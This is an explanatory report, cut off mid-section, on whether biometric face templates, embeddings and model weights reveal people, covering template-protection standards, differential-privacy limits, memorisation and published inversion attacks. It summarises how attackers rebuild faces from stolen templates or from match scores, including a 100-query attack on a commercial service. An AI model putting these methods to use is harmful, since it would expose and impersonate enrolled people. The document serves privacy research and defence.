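# Whether embeddings and trained models reveal the people in their training data

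## Embeddings, biometric templates, model weights and the people behind them

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from an input, such as a face image or a sentence, so that similar inputs get similar lists. Phones, banks and border gates use stored embeddings of faces to recognise people. Search tools and chatbots use stored embeddings of text to find relevant passages. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training it on data that often also comes from people.

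Biometric templates and model weights are both unintelligible to someone who opens the file. Two research fields have studied, mostly separately, whether they can still reveal information about people. Biometric engineers have studied stored face and fingerprint records for about twenty-five years, while machine-learning researchers study models. The two fields use different terms and, more confusingly, tend to worry about different people.

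### From a face to 512 numbers

A face recognition system starts with a photograph, which biometric engineers call the sample. Software finds the face, crops and straightens it, and passes it to a neural network that outputs a list of numbers. At enrolment, the system stores this list as the person's template, the reference for all later comparisons. When somebody claims to be that person, the system computes a second list from a new photograph and measures how far apart the two lists are. Engineers used to design the features in a template by hand. *Deep Learning in the Field of Biometric Template Protection* (Rathgeb, Kolberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how networks trained on huge sets of images have since taken over much of that work. In modern face recognition, the template is therefore an embedding.

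A common length is 512 numbers. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, tried five openly available face models, and all five produced lists of that length. As a rule no single number stands for the width of the nose or the colour of the eyes. What matters is the direction of the whole list, taken as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions, and the usual way to compare two such arrows u and v is the cosine distance:

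d(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they stand at right angles.

Two photographs of one person never give exactly the same embedding, because light, pose and age change, so the operator has to choose a threshold and accept any pair of embeddings whose distance falls below it. To measure the errors a threshold produces, the same researchers took ten images of each of 337 people and compared every possible pair: 15,165 pairs showing one person twice and 5,661,600 showing two different people. A system's false match rate is the share of different-person pairs it wrongly accepts, and its false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs it wrongly rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. At a false match rate of 0.01%, the system accepts about one stranger in 10,000, and an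 attacker with enough strangers' photographs can try them all. Rathgeb and colleagues put the security of such a system at about 13 bits (−log₂ 0.0001), far below the 128 bits of an ordinary encryption key.

Text models do the same with sentences. "The invoice is overdue" and "they still haven't paid us" have no words in common, but a good model gives them embeddings that are close together. A hospital can embed every document it holds and answer a query by fetching the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. The stored embedding of a doctor's note is related to the patient roughly as a face template is related to the person whose face it describes, even though the hospital usually isn't trying to identify anyone.

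### How training sets the weights

A neural network gets from an image to an embedding by a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are mostly the numbers it multiplies by. A face model has millions of them, a large language model many billions. They start out random. Developers then run a batch of training examples through the model, compute a loss (a number that is high when the outputs are bad), and shift every weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss L:

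w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. They repeat this many times. For a face model, the training set contains many people, with many photographs of each, and the loss falls when the model places photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text.

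Developers can delete the photographs once training ends. The small changes that each person's photographs made to the model's weights remain, mixed with the changes from everyone else's. Nobody can look up one person's contribution in the weights the way an administrator can find and erase a customer's row in a template database. That contribution may still be recoverable, though, because a model can fit particular examples very closely.

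### Enrolled people and training individuals

An enrolled person is someone whose sample was used to create a stored embedding, while a training individual is someone whose data was used to train the model. The same person can be both, for instance if a bank trains a face model on the customers it enrolls. Often they are different people, because developers can build a recognition system with a pre-trained model. In *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems*, Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel (2021) attribute much of the field's work on protecting face features to the availability of such models.

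In the comparison of five models, for example, the researchers ran existing models on images of 604 people. Some had filmed themselves on phones, while others sat in the driver's seat of a car in front of a near-infrared camera. These 604 are in effect the enrolled people. The training individuals are the people in the photographs that the models' developers used, and the experiment did not study them.

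Embedding inversion, which biometric engineers call template inversion, means reconstructing an input, or something close to it, from its embedding. If a thief copies a bank's face templates and rebuilds a recognisable face from one of them, the bank's customer is exposed, but the thief learns nothing about the training data, because a face model has to work for people whose pictures its developers never had. A good reconstruction of someone outside the training set is evidence of how much detail the embedding retains. Inversion might reveal something about the training data indirectly if reconstructions were sharper for faces in the training set than for other faces, but showing that would take a separate test of both groups.

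Proof that a woman's photographs were used to train a model is not proof that any system stores a biometric template of her.

### How template protection arose

In the early 2000s the companies that sold biometric systems told their customers that nobody could get from a template back to an image. Adler (2003), in *Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates*, collected their reasons. A template recorded features and not pieces of the picture. It drew on a small part of the image, took up only a few hundred bytes, and came in a secret format. People therefore treated templates as non-identifiable data, much like the scrambled passwords that a website keeps. (Data protection law would now ask whether a template is personal data, which in the EU means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person.)

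The belief did not last. In 2001 C. J. Hill, a student at the Australian National University, reverse-engineered one vendor's fingerprint format and generated images that the vendor's own software accepted. Adler then did something similar for faces without using the template. His program sent images to a recognition server, which returned a score for how well each one matched a stored person. Starting from a face in a local collection, the program added a little of one standard facial pattern at a time and kept whatever improved the score. The score levelled off after about 2,500 rounds. In the run that Adler plotted, it had risen from 0.72 (two very dissimilar people) to 0.94 (a very probable match), and the picture had taken on the target's eyebrows, nose and mouth. Encrypting the template would not have prevented the attack, which used only scores. An attacker who had the unencrypted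 template could reverse most face and iris templates of the period with even less work. Adler (2007), in *Biometric System Security*, called this reversal trivial because the template y was close to a linear function of the image x, y = Hx, so the pseudo-inverse of H, a standard matrix operation, can be used to recover an approximate x.

Three IBM researchers, Ratha, Connell and Bolle, proposed cancelable biometrics in *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems* (2001) because a stolen biometric is hard to replace. They compared the problem to credit card theft, where the bank cancels the stolen number and issues another. Their patent, *System and method for distorting a biometric for transactions with enhanced security*, points out that someone whose fingerprint is stolen has only nine other fingers to use, and someone whose face is stolen has no replacement.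 "I cannot cancel my face," Ratha said in Computerworld's *IBM works toward replaceable biometrics*. They proposed distorting the sample or template in a repeatable way before storing it, and changing the distortion if the stored version was stolen.

The usual way of protecting passwords does not work for biometric templates. A website can store a hash of a password, a scrambled version that no one can feasibly unscramble, because the user types exactly the same password every time. A new photograph of the same person gives slightly different numbers, which produce a completely different hash. Templates can be encrypted instead, but with ordinary encryption the system must decrypt the template before each comparison.

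Ratha (2010), in *Performance evaluation of cancelable biometrics*, wrote down what the distortion T has to achieve, with D for the distance between two samples and t for the threshold:

- Different people stay apart: if D(x₁, x₂) > t, then D(T(x₁), T(x₂)) > t.
- The same person still matches: if D(x₁, x₂) < t, then D(T(x₁), T(x₂)) < t.
- The distorted version does not match the original: D(x, T(x)) > t.
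- Two distortions of one person do not match each other: D(T₁(x), T₂(x)) > t.

These conditions don't prevent a thief from undoing the distortion, so a replaceable template can still reveal the face. Ratha acknowledged that anyone holding the key to one IBM construction could invert it, and proposed a further step to prevent this.

### The requirements of ISO/IEC 24745

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC first issued ISO/IEC 24745, a standard on protecting biometric information, in 2011. The second edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), states the requirements for irreversibility and unlinkability more explicitly.

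Irreversibility means that a thief who copies the face database for an office door should not be able to work back from the stored templates to the faces. Under the strict ISO/IEC wording, knowledge of the stored reference "cannot be used to determine any information" about the data it came from. Rathgeb and colleagues require only that reconstructing the original be infeasible. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel cite work showing that face features reveal gender, race and age. A template that leaked only those attributes could meet the weaker requirement but would fail the ISO/IEC one. Taken literally, the ISO/IEC wording is hard for any usable template to satisfy once an attacker can run comparisons, since a successful match is already information about the face.

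Unlinkability concerns templates held in different databases. Gomez-Barrero (2025), in *ISO/IEC 30136 Performance Testing of Template Protection Schemes*, describes one person enrolled with a bank, an employer and several online services, and an attacker who compares the templates to find out which belong to the same person. ISO/IEC require that templates "cannot be linked to each other" or to the person they came from. Plain embeddings from a single face model fail this requirement because the model is designed to place two pictures of the same face close together. Ratha's last condition is weaker than unlinkability because it rules out a match only by the system's own measure of distance, and an attacker can use a different one.

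Unlinkability also has a drawback: if each enrolment produces an unlinkable template, staff cannot tell when somebody has enrolled twice. This matters in face recognition for humanitarian aid, theackground to *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel, 2026), because somebody might enrol twice to collect a double share.

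Renewability means that a template can be replaced. After a breach, the bank revokes its customer's old template, so the stolen copy stops working, and makes a new one from the same face. ISO/IEC treats revoking and replacing separately, as revocability and renewability; cancelability is the older name for the combination. Gomez-Barrero describes renewability and unlinkability as diversity in time and in space, which is a fair summary because both need many templates from one face that have no visible relation to each other.

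Engineers also require that recognition accuracy not fall much. Rathgeb and colleagues count this among the requirements of ISO/IEC 24745, although the standard's own headings for security and privacy requirements do not include it. The requirement is essential because a scheme that replaced every template with zeros would be irreversible and unlinkable but could not recognise anyone.

All of this protects enrolled people. ISO/IEC define the biometric data subject as the individual whose data is within the biometric system. Under their definitions, a stored reference may be a neural network, but only one attributed to a particular person, such as a statistical model of one speaker's voice. When a network is trained on thousands of strangers and used to compute everyone's templates, the definitions do not obviously cover those strangers.

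The old objection that faces are not secret, because anyone can photograph one in the street, has some force against using a face as a password but much less against protecting a database of face templates. A single theft from a database exposes everyone enrolled, and the templates are usually stored with names and other records. Adler noticed that biometric engineers assume biometrics are secret when they worry about theft and deny it when they worry about covert photography.

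### Tests for training individuals

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record or person was in its training data. The tester already has the record, and an unusually low loss on it is a common clue that it was included. Training-data extraction recovers the records themselves from the model's outputs or weights, as when someone prompts a language model until it prints a stranger's telephone number.

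Researchers grade membership tests, which try to tell whether someone was in the training data, in two ways. The AUC is the probability that a test scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate is the share of members a test finds when it may wrongly flag only, say, one in a thousand non-members.

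The two measures can disagree badly. A test might give ten members out of 1,000 a higher score than any non-member and score everyone else at random. Its AUC would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing, yet it would identify those ten people without any false positives. A false positive here is an outsider wrongly named as a member of the training set, unlike a false match in face recognition, which is a stranger wrongly accepted as an enrolled person.

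## What can be proved about leakage

A successful membership test or reconstruction attack shows that data leaks, but a failed one doesn't prove that nothing does. Proofs can establish general limits, as long as their assumptions hold. It has been proved that no scheme can protect stored templates beyond a certain level, and differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a model trained on their data.

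### Guessing faces against a stolen template

A thief who has copied a protected template and can run the system's comparison offline can find a matching photograph without reversing the transform. The thief applies the system's transform to a stranger's photograph, compares the result with the stolen template, and repeats this with other strangers until one matches. Each try succeeds with a probability equal to the false match rate (FMR), so Durbet and Lafourcade (2024), in *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security*, put the average number of tries at 1/FMR. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 10,000 tries, or about 13.3 bits of security. Half of all such attacks succeed within about 6,900 tries. Making the transform harder to reverse doesn't change these numbers, because the attack only runs it forwards.

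At this point the thief has a photograph that the system matches to the customer, but the face in it may be someone else's. If the stored template is made of bits, the thief can use this match to recover all of it. *Untargeted Near-collision Attacks on Biometrics* (Durbet, Grollemund and Thiry-Atighehchi, 2023) gives an upper bound of n + 2t further comparisons, where n is the template's length and t is the number of differing bits the system tolerates. Someone who already suspects whose template it is can check with one photograph of that person and a single comparison.

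A thief who steals a whole database can more easily find a face that matches someone in it. If N people are enrolled and matches are independent, the median number of faces the thief has to try is about ln 2 / (N × FMR), where FMR is the false match rate. For 1,000 people and an FMR of about 1 in 10,000, that is seven faces, though the thief must compare each of them with all 1,000 templates.

The calculation assumes that the thief can run the comparison. If the transform needs a secret key that the system keeps elsewhere, a thief without the key cannot test guesses. Once the key leaks too, the relevant false match rate is the rate for impostors who present their own face with the victim's key. *Relations among Security Metrics for Template Protection Algorithms* (2012) defines this rate as a separate measure. The rate for impostors without the key can be much lower, but it has little relevance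 to this attack.

The calculation also assumes that the thief picks strangers at random, but a clever thief would start with the face that matches the most people. Fuller, Reyzin and Smith (2016), in *When are Fuzzy Extractors Possible?*, measure security against that best first guess. They call it fuzzy min-entropy:

H = −log₂ ( max over w′ of P(W lies within distance t of w′) )

W is the unknown person's reading and w′ is the guess. The best guess matches at least as often as the average guess, so H cannot exceed −log₂ FMR, where FMR is the average false match rate. If one face matched 1 in 1,000 people, H would be just under 10 bits even if the FMR were 1 in 10,000. Fuller and colleagues proved that H limits the keys that fuzzy extractors (schemes that derive a repeatable key from noisy readings) can safely produce, even when attackers have limited computing power.

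All of this gives only an upper bound on security. A transform that anyone could invert in a second might have the same false match rate as a very secure one.

The ceiling rises only if the system makes fewer false matches. Reaching the 128 bits of an ordinary encryption key would take a false match rate of 2⁻¹²⁸. Durbet and Lafourcade cite rates as low as 10⁻⁸ for the best face systems, which corresponds to 26.6 bits. They point out that nobody can observe a rate below one divided by the number of comparisons. One photograph of each of the world's 8 billion people would give about 3 × 10¹⁹ pairs, so a test on all of humanity could demonstrate only about 65 bits.

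Protected templates fall in the same range. *Deep Face Fuzzy Vault* (2021) reports about 20 to 22 bits on the harder of two face datasets, and warns that figures based on the size of the secret key greatly overstate security. *Multi-Biometric Fuzzy Vault based on Face and Fingerprints* (Rathgeb, Tams and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 30 bits for a face combined with four fingerprints, but its 196,614 comparisons between different people were too few to observe such a low false-match rate directly. Thirty bits means about a billion tries, which would take one processor about twelve days at a millisecond each.

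### Differential privacy

Guessed faces put enrolled people at risk. For people in the training data, the main formal tool is differential privacy. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, Near and Darais (2023) describe it as a promise that an analysis will give about the same result whether or not you contribute your data.

Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness, D a dataset that contains a certain record, and D′ the same dataset without it. In the definition that Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, use, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair taken in either order and every set S of possible outputs,

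P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means the record barely changes the odds of any outcome. The δ allows for rare exceptions, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

The limit on membership tests follows in two steps. A test looks at the trained model and answers yes or no, so let S be the set of all models for which it answers yes. If the record was in the training data, the test says yes with probability P(M(D) ∈ S), which is its true positive rate (TPR). If the record was not there, the test wrongly says yes with probability P(M(D′) ∈ S), its false positive rate (FPR). Putting these into the definition gives the limit in the form that *That which we call private* (2019) uses:

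TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The limit holds for any test, even one run by someone with unlimited computing power who knows every other record in the dataset.

For large ε the right-hand side soon passes 100% and the limit is useless. Swapping D and D′ and applying the definition to the test's "no" answers gives another one:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − FPR)

Kairouz and colleagues proved that the two limits together are equivalent to differential privacy. The middle column below shows the lower of the two at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

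| ε | Highest possible TPR, knowing only ε, with δ near 0 | Highest possible TPR with Gaussian noise, δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 7.8% |

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, a tester who accepts one false alarm per thousand non-members can identify at most 2.7 of every thousand members. At ε = 8, the definition of differential privacy alone allows the tester to identify nearly all members.

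The last column shows why that figure can be misleading. Developers usually train with a method called DP-SGD, which caps how far any one example can push the weights at each step and then adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, argue that one pair of ε and δ leaves out most of what is known about such a method. They describe it instead by a single number μ, with the limit

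TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their conversion gives μ = 1.67 for ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and so 7.8%. Some algorithm with ε = 8 could expose almost everyone, but DP-SGD with typical settings does not. For an image classifier trained at ε = 8, Gomez and colleagues found that a test with 10% false positives could reach a true positive rate of at most 61%. From ε and δ alone the limit would have been above 99.9%.

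The same curve limits how often an attacker can rebuild a record or guess a missing attribute. If an attacker would succeed 0.1% of the time without seeing the model, their success rate with it is also at most 7.8%.

Developers accept ε values like 8 because smaller values require more noise, which lowers accuracy. Gomez and colleagues list results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. A classifier trained from scratch was right 81.4% of the time at ε = 8 and 56.8% at ε = 1. Starting from a model already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, raised the figure at ε = 1 to 94.7%. In that case, the guarantee covers only the CIFAR-10 pictures, so it doesn't protect people who appear in ImageNet.

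### Records, people and loose limits

The D and D′ in the definition might differ by one photograph or by everything that one person contributed. This choice is the unit of privacy, and Near and Darais warn that two guarantees with identical ε and δ are not comparable if their units differ. The unit matters a lot for face models because their training sets have many photographs of each person. Suppose the guarantee is ε = 0.5 per photograph, with δ at zero, and a woman has 20 photographs in the set. Removing them one at a time multiplies the odds by up to e^0.5 each time, so the guarantee for her as a person is only ε = 10. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, that allows a test to detect her presence in the set almost with certainty.

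A large ε doesn't show that a model leaks much. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) treats a proven guarantee as an upper limit on leakage and a validated attack as a lower limit, with the actual leakage somewhere between them. The proof must cover the worst possible dataset and the most exposed record in it, while an actual release may be far from that case. Similarly, a model trained without differential privacy has no proven limit, but that isn't evidence that it has memorised anyone. The proof also assumes that the developers implemented the method correctly, and a programming mistake can leave a model with a small reported ε and no protection.

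Some releases unavoidably reveal whose data they include. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) proves this for an organisation that publishes d averages over n people, with a typical error of α in each. The tester has one person's record and knows the true population averages. For each published average, the tester multiplies the record's deviation from the population average by the published figure's deviation from that same average, then adds up the products. The sum varies around zero with a spread of roughly α√d for an outsider, and is higher by about d/n for a member, because the member's own values pulled each published average slightly towards them. With 1,000 people, 100,000 averages and only ordinary sampling error, the shift is about 100 and the spread about 10, so members are easy to distinguish from outsiders. No procedure that publishes this many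 averages this accurately can have a small ε. The result doesn't transfer directly to the weights of a neural network, because they are not simple averages.

### Why learning may require memorising

Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) offers a reason why accuracy and privacy might conflict in trained models too. A learning algorithm memorises the label y of an example x to the extent that this difference is large:

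P(model trained with the example predicts y for x) − P(model trained without it predicts y for x)

Suppose a hospital trains a model to name the disease in a scan. A few diseases are common, but many are so rare that each appears only once among 10,000 training scans. A single scan isn't enough to determine whether its disease will occur in 1 of every 10,000 future patients or 1 in 10 million. Fitting the scan's label does almost no harm to accuracy if the disease never recurs, and helps if it does. When data has a "long tail" of rare kinds, enough of them recur to affect accuracy noticeably. If 1,000 diseases appear in only one training scan each, and each accounts on average for 1 in 20,000 future cases, a model that gets them all wrong adds 1,000/20,000, or 5 percentage points, to its error rate.

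A model trained with strong differential privacy must mislabel most training scans whose labels it can't infer from the other scans. If 100 diseases are equally likely, a model that never saw such a scan guesses its label correctly 1% of the time. Training on the scan can raise this to at most 2.7% when ε = 1 and δ is near 0. The loss of accuracy mainly affects future patients with rare diseases.

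The argument applies only when the data has a long tail, the rare labels cannot be inferred from the common ones, and the developer wants close to the best possible accuracy. It is also about memorising labels, and a model could memorise which disease a scan shows without retaining enough to reproduce the scan. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes later work that used information theory to extend the argument to unique data points themselves, but states that it is unclear how closely these theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

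Even where the argument holds, some memorised records may not have been useful. *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023) points out that the algorithm can't distinguish a valuable rare example from a mislabelled or worthless one, so it is likely to memorise both. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues, more favourably, that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

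### How much a model can hold

The only strict limit on how much a model can memorise is the size of its file, as a parameter stored in 16 bits can hold at most 16 bits of information. Measured capacities are lower. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so anything the models retained had to be memorised. The total amount memorised rose as the training data grew, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

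Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares that figure with the roughly 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li obtained with made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter using random labels, or 0.83 if the fitted line is forced through zero. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter in one case for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of an existing model.

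These figures measure what particular training runs stored, and they count different things. The adapter study counts a random sequence only after the adapter has compressed it below 704 bits. For several models, the reading on the largest dataset was zero because no sequence had fallen below that threshold, even though training had clearly changed the adapter in at least one of them. The study therefore presents its capacity figures as lower bounds.

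At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. Spread evenly over a trillion words of training text, that is 0.0036 bits per word, but a model need not spread its capacity evenly. A ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits, so the same model would have room for roughly 100 million of them. Morris and colleagues found that unintended memorisation falls once the data exceeds a model's capacity and the model starts to generalise. This suggests a lower risk for the typical record in a huge dataset, but it doesn't establish that a record is safe if it is unusual or appears many times.

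### Two different guarantees

Template protection guards an enrolled person's face against a thief who has data computed from it. Differential privacy limits one person's influence on a result computed from many people's data.

Under differential privacy, a template that is good at recognising its owner cannot have a small ε if anyone holding it can compare it with a new photograph. Here M takes one face and outputs its template, and the neighbouring input is somebody else's face. Comparing the template with a new photograph of the first person then tests whose face went in. If the system accepts the right person 99% of the time and a stranger 0.01% of the time, the membership limit with δ = 0 requires 0.99 ≤ e^ε × 0.0001, so ε is at least 9.2. This is essentially the 13.3 bits of the guessing attack, expressed in natural logarithms. Model weights can have a small ε, because a face model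 doesn't have to recognise the people it was trained on.

The guarantees for training data and for stored templates protect different people. If a bank uses a face model trained with differential privacy, there is a proven limit on what the model's weights reveal about the people in the training photographs, but the embeddings of the bank's own customers are as detailed as before. Protecting those customers' templates does not protect the people in the training photographs.

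A bank can revoke a stolen template and issue a new one, but privacy losses from repeated releases add up. Kairouz and colleagues start from the standard result that k releases, each with parameters ε and δ, together have a guarantee no weaker than kε and kδ. They then prove a tighter bound for cases where a slightly larger δ is acceptable. By the simple sum, a developer who retrains on the same people every month at ε = 1 and publishes each model can promise them only ε = 12 after a year. Withdrawing the older models doesn't reduce the total if others have already copied them.

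## Experiments that rebuild a face or a text from its embedding

The guessing attack produces a face that the system accepts, which may be a stranger's. Embedding inversion tries to recover the enrolled person's own face or the words of a stored text. Researchers mostly have to find out by experiment how close an attacker can get. Attackers often get very close when the embeddings are unprotected, but conditions differ a lot between experiments.

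### How an inversion works

The attacker needs a stolen embedding and a way to run the same embedding model on inputs of their own. That is often easy, because many models are free to download and companies sell access to others by the query. The attacker collects public photographs, such as the 70,000 faces of the FFHQ collection, and runs each one through the model. The result is 70,000 pairs, each made of a photograph x and its embedding t. A second network, the generator G, then learns to produce the photograph from the embedding. Training lowers a loss of roughly this form:

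L = ‖x − G(t)‖² + λ ‖t − E(G(t))‖²

Here E is the embedding model and λ is a weight. The first term is small when the reconstruction resembles the original pixel by pixel, and the second is small when the two images have nearly the same embedding.

After training, the attacker feeds the stolen embedding to G, which produces a picture. The attacker has no photograph of the victim to compare it with and doesn't need one, because they can embed the picture and measure its distance from the stolen embedding. If the distance is small, a system that stores the stolen embedding will probably accept the picture.

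The generator fills in details that the embedding doesn't specify, such as the background, with things that were common in its own training pictures. A sharp and convincing portrait is therefore weak evidence of leakage, and only the details that match the particular person should count.

### From match scores to generators

Adler's 2003 program had no template and improved a face step by step, keeping changes that raised the match score. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues applied the same idea to modern face models in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025). Their program describes a face by 1,024 coordinates c, each of which gives the amount of one standard facial pattern. At every step it picks a random direction u, gets the match scores of the faces at c + u and c − u, and moves c towards the better one in proportion to the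 difference. It uses ten short trial runs to select a starting point, and the whole search takes about 40,000 match scores.

To test the reconstructions, the researchers took pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, and replaced one photograph in each same-person pair with a reconstruction. ArcFace, the face model that had supplied the scores, then distinguished same-person pairs from different-person pairs with 99.78% accuracy, compared with 99.83% for real photographs. FaceNet, a model the program had never queried, reached 92.23%, compared with 99.18% for real photographs. These figures also count the different-person pairs, which contain no reconstructions, so they are not the share of attacks that succeed. When the search ran past about 25,000 steps, ArcFace's score kept rising while FaceNet's levelled off or fell,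 probably because the program was by then fitting quirks of ArcFace rather than the person's face.

An attacker who has stolen a template can rebuild the face without tens of thousands of scores. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) traces the history of the methods. In 2018 Mai and colleagues trained a network to draw a face directly from its embedding, and others refined that design. From 2021 many researchers took a ready-made face generator such as StyleGAN and trained only a small network to turn a template into the generator's input code. Researchers have since used diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in many small steps, for the same purpose.

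### Recent attacks on face templates

Shen and colleagues returned to a purpose-built network because, in their view, recognition systems accepted earlier reconstructions even though the eyes and mouth were visibly wrong. Separate generators draw the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin, and another combines these layers into a full face, using the template again. They trained the network on FFHQ and tested it on LFW. At a false match rate of 0.1%, ArcFace accepted 99.9% of the reconstructions as a match for the photograph behind the template, and 95.1% as a match for a different photograph of the same person. The lower figure is more informative, because a reconstruction could match a single photograph by copying its pose and lighting. The best of the three earlier methods in their comparison reached 69.8%, although another network, from 2024, reached 98.4% in later tests by the same group.

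The two rates were 99.1% and 33.0% on AgeDB, a collection of photographs of people at widely different ages. Genuine photographs of the same person taken decades apart also match less well, so the reconstruction does not account for the whole drop.

A thief might want to use the reconstruction at a second company, which runs a different face model. Shen and colleagues tested six models that were not used to train the generator. Each model compared the LFW reconstructions with another photograph of the same person. At the same 0.1% threshold, the models accepted between 59.5% (FaceNet) and 94.1% (ElasticFace) of the reconstructions. Templates from ElasticFace were harder to invert. ElasticFace accepted 74.3% of the faces reconstructed from them, and FaceNet accepted 45.4%.

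The researchers assume an attacker who can query the face model but not look inside it. But their training reduces the embedding term of the loss, which is usually done by computing gradients through the face model, and that requires access to its internals. An attacker limited to queries might need a stand-in model and get lower success rates.

In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) greatly reduced the training time for inversion. They took a diffusion model that already draws portraits from one face model's embeddings, and trained a three-layer network to translate another model's embeddings into that model's form. One pass through the training pictures took 3 hours on a single graphics card, compared with 51 hours for an earlier method. They then drew five portraits for each of 1,000 people from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity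 pictures, and tested them on four face models other than the one under attack. On average, 83.7% were accepted as matches, ranging from 65.7% to 99.2% by model. The threshold was a false match rate of 1%, ten times looser than the one Shen and colleagues used. Without the translation step, only 7.5% were accepted.

Han and colleagues also attacked four recognition models that disguise the photograph before embedding it. The average stayed above 83% on three models and was 67.6% on the fourth. Disguising the picture does little to protect an embedding that still has to identify the person. Inverting protected templates is a separate problem, and success rates varied widely by scheme. Splitting an embedding across several servers helped more. When the attacker had less than 30% of the numbers and filled in the rest with zeros, 32.5% of the portraits still passed ArcFace.

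In all of these experiments the attacker knows which model produced the stolen template, but a thief who finds a database of unlabelled vectors may not. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five translators, one for each of five families of face model, and a classifier that estimates which family a template belongs to and weights the translators accordingly. They tested the system on LFW templates from models not used in its training. At a false match rate of 0.1%, between 25% and 37% of the reconstructions matched the original photograph, depending on the model, and 15% to 17% matched another photograph of the same person. With earlier inverters, about 0.1% matched the original photograph, the same rate as for photographs of strangers. Keeping the model secret therefore gives some protection, but less than earlier results suggested.

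### An attack with 100 match scores

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, needed no stolen template and far fewer scores than a step-by-step search. They relied on the fact that well-trained face models arrange faces in nearly the same geometry. The attacker chooses 100 photographs whose embeddings, in a face model of the attacker's own, point in almost perpendicular directions. The attacker compares each photograph with the target's account and records the score. If A is the matrix whose rows are the 100 embeddings, and y is the target's unknown embedding, the list of scores s is approximately Ay. A hundred equations cannot fix 512 unknowns, but they give a usable estimate:

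ŷ = Aᵀ S⁻¹ s

The attacker has the system compare the 100 photographs with each other, which is needed only once per system, and records the scores in the matrix S. This matrix corrects for differences between the system's model and the attacker's own. A generator trained on the attacker's model then turns ŷ into a face.

Against Amazon's commercial service Rekognition, 92.8% of the faces built for targets from the LFW face dataset scored at least 99 out of 100, the level Amazon recommends for law enforcement. An earlier attack reached only 0.33% when the researchers repeated it with the same number of queries. They also attacked three open-source models, and 32.6% to 89.3% of the faces passed at a threshold with an estimated false match rate of one in a million. Random guessing would take about a million tries to pass at that threshold. A match score gives an attacker much more information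 than a yes or no, so a false match rate alone overstates the security of a system that returns scores.

The faces that passed Rekognition do not look like their targets, though some scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the same person. Such a face could help a thief log in to a customer's bank account, but it would reveal little about what the customer looks like. Kim and colleagues submitted image files directly, so a camera that checks for a live person would be a further obstacle to logging in.

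Testing whether a reconstruction looks like the original person requires human judges. In a survey by Shen, Gan and Xia, 156 people saw reconstructions from the layered method and picked the right original out of four photographs 91.8% of the time. The three wrong photographs were chosen at random from LFW, so many probably differed from the right one in sex, age or skin colour. Using photographs of people who look alike would have tested more strictly whether the reconstruction shows a specific person or only someone of the same general type.

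### Encoders that nobody trained to recognise faces

Many companies embed pictures for other purposes, such as finding duplicates or detecting forged documents. They use general image encoders such as CLIP (trained to match pictures with captions), DINOv2 and DINOv3 (trained on pictures without labels), and SSCD (trained to detect copied images). *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) measured how well these encoders tell people apart. The researchers work at Persona, an identity-verification company with a stake in the result.

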